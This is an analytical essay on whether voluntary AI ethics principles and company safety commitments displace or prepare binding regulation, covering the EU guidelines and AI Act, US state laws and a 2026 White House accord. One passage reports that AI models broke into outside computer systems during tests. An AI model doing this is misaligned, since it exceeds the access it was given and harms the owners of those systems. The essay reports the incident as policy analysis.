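Support for banning local data centres fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards, and support for banning more powerful AI fell by 42. A moderate proposal appears to have crowded out a stricter one, but the moderate option was also binding. The question wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a law that would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks, such as help with making biological weapons. The data centre question also mentioned job protections, which may have attracted people who cared little about AI safety.

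A forced choice also differs from an experiment like Malhotra and colleagues' because people can switch answers without changing their minds. Someone who likes safeguards best and no rules least will choose a ban when the alternative is no rules, and safeguards when those are offered instead. The fall from 57% to 38% shows that about a fifth of voters supported the ban only because the other option was worse, not that hearing about safeguards made a ban less appealing in itself.

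The question about government review comes closer to the choice between easy and hard rules. Participants chose required review over voluntary review by almost three to one. Under voluntary review, companies could let the government test their most advanced models before release but did not have to. An earlier question had told participants that the government was already working with major AI companies to test models before release, and most still wanted required review. But the poll had no comparison group that was not told this, so it cannot show whether knowing about a voluntary arrangement reduces demand for a required one.

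Another survey allows a rough check on whether voluntary measures relieve public pressure for regulation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI developers to submit their models voluntarily for a security review, as the Miami Herald reported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 68% of 1,320 American adults surveyed from mid-June to mid-July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as in the spring. If the order relieved public pressure, the effect was too small to notice, or other news about AI offset it. Many people may never have heard of the order, which would make this a weak test.

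### From survey answers to international agreements

These experiments could all underestimate pressure relief. After the 1963 test ban and the aerosol bans, the main change was in public attention. Someone can support a law as strongly as before and still stop reading about it, donating or going to meetings. A rating from 0 to 100 would miss that change, and the survey may also hide it by reminding people of a problem they might otherwise have ignored.

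The experiments could also exaggerate crowding out. Participants read that every company in an industry has joined a programme, which seldom happens, and they usually hear no rebuttal. In practice, campaigners can accuse the companies of greenwashing, and the Swiss research suggests that this works. Asking people the same question twice may affect their answers too. Some may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, while others may guess that the researchers expect a change and adjust their answer to match. Such guessing could be why Kim and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared the same people before and after than when they compared separate groups.

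Small changes in support can still matter in a close vote, and the Swiss amendment won the popular vote by less than one and a half percentage points. But a two-point fall in average support on a 0–100 scale might not change any votes, because it could come from strong supporters becoming slightly less enthusiastic.

Agreements between governments differ from companies' programmes in ways that could make pressure relief stronger or weaker. A company that changes its products has dealt with part of the problem, while governments that sign a declaration may have changed nothing yet. Voters who noticed the difference would have less reason to be satisfied with the declaration. On the other hand, Walmart's efforts appeared to reassure people that the company would not fight regulation. A government that signs a declaration and then says no treaty is necessary gives its voters no such reassurance.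 If membership impresses voters as it did in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, a shallow agreement signed by nearly every country could also reduce demand more than a deep one among a few.

Rudolph and colleagues tested the effect of an international text directly. Before the other questions, about half of their 3,010 participants read a short summary of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It said that countries must ensure their companies act responsibly abroad and that people harmed by a company have a right to compensation. It also said that each country could decide whether and how to put the principles into law, so participants learned that the principles were not binding.

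Learning about this soft law raised demand for hard law. Among people who had not read the summary, liability made a policy about 5 points more likely to win than round tables did, compared with 12 points among those who had read it. Those who had read it were also more likely to regard strict rules as good behaviour, and less likely to think that liability would put Swiss companies at a disadvantage.

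Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an easy agreement between governments, and it supports the stepping-stone view. But the summary covered what countries and companies ought to do, without any claim that governments had solved the problem or were making progress. Ministers tend to make such claims after signing a declaration. The same agreement might raise demand when campaigners cite it as an unmet obligation but lower demand when a government presents it as an accomplishment.

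On average the summary increased support for strict rules, but support fell among participants with little concern for the environment or for living conditions in poor countries. Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer (2022), in *Online Appendix for 'Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods'*, note that the amendment failed to win over rural swing cantons, whose residents tend to be more conservative. A soft international text could thus strengthen the campaign for a binding law while making it harder to win votes from people outside the campaign.

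## Principles for ethical AI

Between about 2016 and 2020, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of statements of principles for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Most included fairness, transparency and safety, and few created any legal duty. Critics soon argued that companies were promoting these principles to keep governments from passing laws, while others expected the principles to shape those laws. The European Union is the best test of these two views, because it commissioned ethics guidelines in 2018 and adopted a binding AI law in 2024.

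### Who wrote the principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents setting out principles for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and industry alliances 4, together a little over a quarter. Government agencies and intergovernmental organisations wrote 26, so industry did not dominate the writing. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the documents. No African or South American country produced one of its own.

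No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Only 14 mentioned sustainability, and only 6 mentioned solidarity.

The documents agreed much less about what anyone should do. Transparency, for example, could mean publishing source code, disclosing where the data came from or explaining a decision in plain language. Data protection authorities and non-profit groups were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. An audit can let outsiders find fault with a company, whereas the company can carry out a technical solution without showing it to anyone.

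In May 2019 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries adopted a set of principles for AI. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent, robust and secure, and the people who run it should be accountable. The text is not legally binding and forbids no particular use, so it is a clear example of an easy agreement. *From What to How* (2019) compares it with the EU guidelines and with principles issued in Beijing the same month. The three texts overlap a good deal, but the paper calls the consensus fragile because they use different terms that may not mean the same thing.

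### Are the principles too vague to guide anyone?

Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide disagreements that emerge only when somebody has to apply those terms.

Suppose a bank uses a tool to predict which borrowers will default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, only 20 would. In both groups the tool flags 80% of the future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in the first group, or 20%, but only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. The bank can call the tool fair because its flags are equally accurate in both groups, while a reliable borrower in the first group can call it unfair because the bank is four times as likely to turn them away by mistake as a reliable borrower in the second. As long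 as the tool makes errors and the groups default at different rates, nobody can equalise all of these figures, so a bank that has promised to be fair still has to choose which ones to equalise.

Medicine also relies on broad principles, and Mittelstadt argues that they work better there. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient first, whereas developers answer to employers whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect. AI development also had no equivalent to medicine's ethics committees, licensing boards and long record of past cases, which turn principles into specific rules and allow the profession to punish misconduct.

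Mittelstadt based this on a review of what the AI initiatives had published and on earlier research about medical ethics. That is good evidence that the principles had little depth of their own. He adds that company declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate, but this is a claim about policymakers, which reading the principles cannot establish.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a paper written mostly by Google researchers, accepts that critics have found the principles vague and proposes that a company's own auditors test each system against the company's declared principles before release. This partly answers the critics, because the company would at least have to decide what its principles meant. But it would still choose the standard and employ the auditors, and it could drop the standard later.

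### The charge of ethics washing

In slides for a European Parliament event, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU's expert group, defined ethics washing as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). Ethics washing in this sense is deliberate crowding out, so anyone alleging it needs evidence of both a motive and an effect.

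*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) was among the first publications to make the charge, and it cites a May 2018 talk by Chris Marsden for the term. One of Wagner's examples is a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government. Here a company used ethics to deflect criticism under an existing law rather than to prevent a new one.

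Wagner's other example is the European Commission's plan to base voluntary AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for applying those rights to digital technology. Under voluntary guidelines, people whose rights a company ignored would have no legal remedy, and the Commission would probably act only after frequent and well-publicised violations. He proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ethical commitments from empty ones. Among other things, the commitments should provide for independent outside oversight, not replace human rights, and make clear what happens when they conflict with the law.

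The most detailed accusation came from Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argues that technology companies funded academic work on ethics as part of a lobbying strategy. Companies could accept voluntary principles, or mild laws requiring technical adjustments, but opposed laws that would restrict or ban a product. Talk of bias and fairness suited this position because it treated the product as something to improve.

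Ochigame's inside evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that five large technology companies founded in 2016. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues thought courts should not use such tools at all, but the draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. After objections, the staff added that many experts opposed detaining anyone on a score alone without an individual hearing. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say".

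These messages are good evidence that an industry-led group softened its academic members' advice. They do not show that ethics prevented a law, since the partnership was commenting on one that legislators had already drafted. Ochigame also concedes that none of the big companies in the partnership sold tools of this kind, so they had little to lose.

Facial recognition is a better test because those companies did sell it, or hoped to. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville banned its use by city authorities, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require tests for bias rather than a ban. Washington passed a roughly similar law in March 2020. As with the milder Swiss law on corporate responsibility, a moderate binding rule competed with a strict one. The four bans also show that company principles did not stop legislators who wanted to act.

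Companies' motives probably differed. Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activism and research for *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics.

### How the EU expert group lost its red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and then to recommend policies to governments, including possible laws. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the group wanted the guidelines to be practical so that they would not become an "empty PR-exercise". Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission and so had a stake in its reputation.

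Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members for *No red lines*. They count 23 experts from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM. With lobbying associations included, 26 members came from industry, exactly half. Ten came from consumer and civil rights organisations, and only four were specialists in ethics.

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed four: autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

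The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI weakened the wording of its red lines in stages. The law firm Freshfields, which took part in some of the group's workshops, reports in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that a leaked early draft listed red lines that "should not happen on EU-territory". When the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018, these had become "critical concerns". The group acknowledged in the draft that its members disagreed about how serious the concerns were, and it asked for public comments, receiving more than 500. In the final guidelines of April 2019, the concerns became examples in a closing section.

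Metzinger says that industry members pressed for the removal of the red lines. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta the same and named the head of Digitaleurope, the technology industry's main lobbying association in Brussels. The association's head declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl came from different backgrounds and agree on who pressed for the removal, but both were on the losing side.

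Lowest-common-denominator lock-in can start with academics as well as with companies. The draft had a section on long-term risks, such as conscious machines and AI that improves itself beyond human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. It was reduced to a footnote in the final text.

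*European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (greentfrapp, 2019) points out that the guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. Metzinger therefore went slightly too far when he complained that nothing in the final text was non-negotiable. But the guidelines do not list these rights or name a use of AI that would always violate them. In extracts republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", yet also the best in the world on the subject.

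The ethics work also took time from the legal work. In November 2018, the group suspended its discussion of laws because it feared that the guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta note that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter rules. The suspension is the most direct evidence in this case that ethics displaced regulation, but the delay was short. The December draft had scheduled the policy recommendations for May 2019, and the group published them on 26 June.

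### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Those recommendations brought back part of what the guidelines had dropped. The group now called for a ban on using AI for mass scoring of individuals and for stricter rules where the risks were higher. Pachl and the head of Digitaleurope had shared responsibility for drafting the proposals.

That summer Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. In February 2020 she produced a discussion paper instead. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021 and said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested.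 The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

The preamble to the Act refers to the seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The binding articles cover them unevenly. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or banks use to assess borrowers.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What the AI Act does with it |
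|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Requires that people can supervise a high-risk system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Sets quality rules for training data and leaves privacy mainly to existing law |
| Transparency | Requires instructions for users, and notice to people dealing with an AI system |
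| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Requires checks of the data for bias, but sets no general standard of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Leaves most of it to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Requires records, creates regulators and allows fines of up to 7% of world turnover |

The four red lines also had different fates:

| Proposed red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act |
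|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Supports the European Parliament's call for a common binding position | Exempts military uses |
| Scoring of citizens | Asks for openness and a way to opt out | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
| Identification by face | Assumes that people have not consented | Bans most live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Hidden AI systems | Asks developers to make sure people know | Requires notice unless it is obvious |

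The law is therefore stricter on scoring and facial identification than the earlier ethics guidelines. If industry members removed the red lines to prevent bans, they succeeded for only a few years.

The bans have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, which contain most of the seven requirements, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The European Parliament and the member governments backed those dates in 2026.

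The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies need these standards to know, for example, how much accuracy is enough or which bias checks will satisfy a regulator. Mittelstadt had described this problem in 2019. The guidelines gave legislators a list of headings and the Act made them binding, but specialists still had to work out what each heading required in practice. Lobbying by companies that wanted more time also contributed to the delay.

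### Did the guidelines make the law more likely?

Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the expert group, complained about the number of business representatives but expected the guidelines to help future legislation. Its *Laying down the law on AI* argues that the move from voluntary rules to binding ones should be easier because the group had based its principles on rights already in the EU's charter. The Act largely supports this argument, since legislators took over the list of requirements and did not have to negotiate a new one. They also based the Act's legally binding definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's.

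The EU would probably have passed an AI law without the guidelines. The Commission's April 2018 strategy had already promised a suitable legal framework, and politics influenced von der Leyen's promise at least as much as the expert group did. The guidelines mainly affected what the law contained, and perhaps how quickly officials could write it.

Wagner had feared that ethical guidelines would replace enforceable rights. The draft guidelines stated that they were not "a substitute to any form of policymaking or regulation". That statement proves little by itself, but the Commission had also assigned the legal recommendations to the same group from the start. The UN forest forum had a much weaker mandate. The EU could also turn recommendations into law by majority vote, so a single reluctant government could not block the Act as it could block a treaty.

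The success of the guidelines as a draft for legislation also supports a broader defence of ethics. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies misuse ethics to argue for deregulation, but objects to critics who then dismiss the whole subject. These critics treat ethics as if it were just company boards and codes, and an alternative to law and political action. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of reasoning about which policies are justified, and argues that laws need that reasoning as much as voluntary codes do. Metzinger, for example, reached his red lines by ethical argument and lost in a committee, but legislators later adopted some of them in binding form.

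### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles. In them, it pledged not to pursue certain uses, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge had some depth, since Google also decided not to renew the contract.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that companies should work with democratic governments to support national security, among other aims. Google needed no one's consent to do this and broke no law. Mittelstadt had warned that the risk to a company's reputation influences its behavior only while the public is paying attention, and the protests had taken place almost seven years earlier.

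The EU has also weakened its commitments by postponing its rules for high-risk systems. But the Commission had to publish a proposal and win over the Parliament and the member governments, which gave opponents a chance to object. The postponed rules also still have a set date for taking effect.

However, Google's reversal is poor evidence of crowding out. Governments that oppose limits on military AI have their own reasons, and there is no sign that any of them gave up a binding rule because of Google's pledge. Google's employees were the most likely to have relied on the pledge. They had stopped one contract, and without the pledge they might have kept asking for a more durable commitment.

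### Different results in Europe and the United States

In Europe, the principles helped prepare binding rules more than they delayed them. The expert group lost some time on the legal recommendations, but the 2019 elections and the change of Commission at the end of that year made an earlier law unlikely anyway.

The case that ethical principles delayed regulation is stronger in the United States, where companies had principles, funded research on ethics and lobbied for mild rules, and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. A bill introduced in 2019 would have required companies to assess their automated systems for bias and other risks, but it never came to a vote. Yet Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so the principles aren't needed to explain its inaction on AI. The best American evidence comes from Washington state, where Microsoft's support for bias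 tests may have helped persuade legislators to pass a moderate law instead of a ban, though that law was still binding.

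## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would test powerful new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Unlike earlier ethical principles, which mostly named values such as fairness, these promises named tasks a company could do or fail to do. Companies made further rounds of promises in 2024 and 2026. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of them into law. The US Congress has not, and in September 2026 the Speaker of the House pointed to the companies' latest promises when legislation came up.

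### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recount how the first round grew. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

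- attack their own models to look for dangers, and have outsiders do the same (known as red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks to society
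- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to products already on sale. The September signatories' version covered models more powerful than each company's own best model. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, which made the arrangement temporary on paper. The White House announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. But the arrangement gave nobody the job of monitoring the companies.

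The second round came in May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul, one of a series that governments had begun the year before. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would describe which risks the company considered intolerable and how it would test for and reduce them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own limit.

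A promise to abandon a product is demanding, but each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. This was a form of pledge-and-review, with even less review than governments face under the Paris Agreement.

The Seoul commitments required more change from some companies than from others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived, which suggests that the promise made them act sooner than they would have otherwise. About a dozen companies had a framework by then, some only in draft. Several signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

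### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept their commitments, which the White House had not arranged for anyone to do. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company scored 1 on an indicator if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise to advance privacy that did not indicate how to tell whether a company had done so.

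Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while Apple had 13%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Results on single indicators varied even more:

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
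| It reports uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Its trust and safety team has enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did well on promises that took little effort or helped them sell their products. Any developer wants customers to know what its model can do, and all 16 companies got credit for the forum commitment because they had joined a consortium run by a government institute. Few did the things that would let an outsider or an internal safety team interfere with their plans.

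The scores could understate what companies did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. They also have good reason to keep security details private, so the low score on model weights may partly reflect secrecy. On the other hand, half of the companies made no audio or image models and generally received full marks for labelling such content. Labelling accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so these companies could gain 13 percentage points without doing anything. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it.

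The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45%. These scores don't measure depth, meaning how much the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. Downs and colleagues' warning about treaties applies here too, since the companies that signed first may have been those with the least to change. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they did differently because of a promise, which is the information needed to measure depth.

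### From promises to American law

President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October, three months after the first commitments. It mostly addressed federal agencies, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* notes, but it also required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. This made a practice that companies had already promised partly compulsory.

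President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments remained in place. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls Trump's June 2026 order on security reviews a full circle, although the new reviews are voluntary. The binding rule was easier to remove because it depended on a president's signature, whereas an act of Congress would have been harder to undo.

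California came close to a much stronger law. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. Wiener used the voluntary commitments as a reason to legislate, arguing that the bill asked large companies to do what they had already promised to do. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill anyway. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set any such rules.

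Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not base the veto on the companies' promises. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill that Wiener had based partly on their report.

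The 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turned the central promise from Seoul into a legal duty sixteen months after it was made. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The legislature noted in the text that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them told the public enough.

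Wiener's first bill, however, predates the Seoul summit and required a written safety plan, so legislators did not get the idea from the summit. But they may have needed the companies' frameworks to make it uncontroversial, since a company can hardly call a requirement unworkable after meeting it for two years. Anthropic endorsed the 2025 bill, saying it would formalise what leading developers were doing and stop them from cutting back under competitive pressure.

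The voluntary frameworks may have made the law weaker. California dropped the annual audits and the duty of reasonable care, and a company still chooses its own limits. It can even loosen them if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. But most of the retreat can be explained by the fact that Newsom had just vetoed a more demanding bill and Wiener needed his signature.

OpenAI made the clearest attempt in this period to substitute promises for law. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would relieve companies of the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. That August it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. California legislated anyway, and allowed a similar substitution only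 for incident reports, where the state may accept an equivalent federal standard.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary only in the sense that companies can choose whether to sign it. The AI Act already obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code sets out in more detail how to do so. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses has the same duties and must show compliance some other way.

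OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta still has duties under the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them.

| | California bill of 2024 (vetoed) | California law of 2025 | New York law | EU code and AI Act |
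|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write and follow one, and take reasonable care | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Write and follow one, and give it to the regulator |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | None required | Outside evaluation in most cases |
| Serious incidents | Report in 72 hours | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report in 72 hours | Report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
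| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company gains little by offering a voluntary text in place of a law that applies to it anyway. In Europe, the risk is instead that the code could become the most that anyone expects, even though the Act would allow the Commission to ask for more. This could happen because companies took part in the consultations that produced the code's measures, and a signatory can cite those measures in its defence even if they prove too weak.

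### The White House Accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Industry leaders called for government action, and some wanted to slow development. Two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that these warnings were meeting political intransigence in Washington.

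On 29 September more than a dozen technology executives met President Trump at the White House. Afterwards Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for all AI. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven, are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

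- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

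Parts of the accord were not new. The 2023 commitments already included outside red-teaming, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that internal controls and outside auditors also appear in state and federal proposals. But the accord's auditor is supposed to examine the company's whole system of controls, not just test a model as red-teamers do, and report to directors who can overrule managers. A company that builds all four layers properly would face more outside scrutiny than California's law requires.

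The accord has no penalty and gives no government body the power to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which makes it the most obvious legal route against a company that publicly promises an audit and never has it done.

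After listing the steps, the text adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The 2023 signatories agreed to keep their promises until regulation arrived, so they assumed that it would. The 2026 wording leaves open whether it will. It doesn't require anyone to draft anything or to consider the question by a certain date, so it is weaker than even the paragraph that, in 2000, postponed a forest treaty for five years. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which legislators could later use.

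People at the meeting read the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used almost the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and credited the president. Basu interpreted Sacks as treating the job as done.

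### Whether the accord displaced Senator Warner's bill

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting.

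Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and the bill did not yet have a number. Cruz's objection is therefore little evidence of how senators would have voted, but the bill's prospects were poor anyway. Under the ordinary procedure, it would have needed 60 Senate votes to end debate, a majority in the House, and the president's signature, and both the House Speaker and the president opposed regulation.

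The suspicion that the accord replaced the bill rests mainly on remarks by the Speaker, Mike Johnson. Outside the White House that afternoon, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but did not commit to any legislation. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that he also spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short. The accord contains none, but someone who heard only Johnson could have concluded that enforceable rules were on their way. Pressure for legislation would begin to ease in this way. Johnson's praise for external review is also relevant because outside auditors were the feature that made voluntary programmes most reassuring in the Swiss survey experiment.

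But if the accord had changed people's minds, their positions on 29 September should have differed from those they held before the accord. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) recorded the views of most of the main figures two weeks earlier, so one can compare their positions before and after.

| | 15 September or shortly before | 29 September |
|---|---|---|
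| President Trump | Called the warnings a "hoax" and opposed new restrictions | Praised the companies' "self-policing" |
| Speaker Johnson | Thought companies could regulate themselves | Praised the companies' principles and promised only to deliberate |
| Senator Cruz | Was working on another AI bill | Objected to Warner's bill and was still working on the other one |
| Senator Thom Tillis, Republican | Wanted industry to write rules first, some of which Congress could make law | Wanted self-imposed rules and some form of certification |
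| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | Wanted a federal testing programme | Wanted mandatory tests before release, and planned a bill on companies' liability |

None of the five moved towards voluntary rules. Johnson had a new argument for a position he already held, much as Brazil and Nigeria did when they proposed a stronger forest forum instead of a treaty. The administration's preference was also public. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

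Cruz objected to Warner's bill without citing the accord. He said the bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing variety of state rules, and warned against legislating in haste while competing with China. His own bill, with the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, concerned catastrophic risks from AI. His stated reasons may have been partly tactical, but if he had wanted to use the accord as an excuse, he would presumably have mentioned it.

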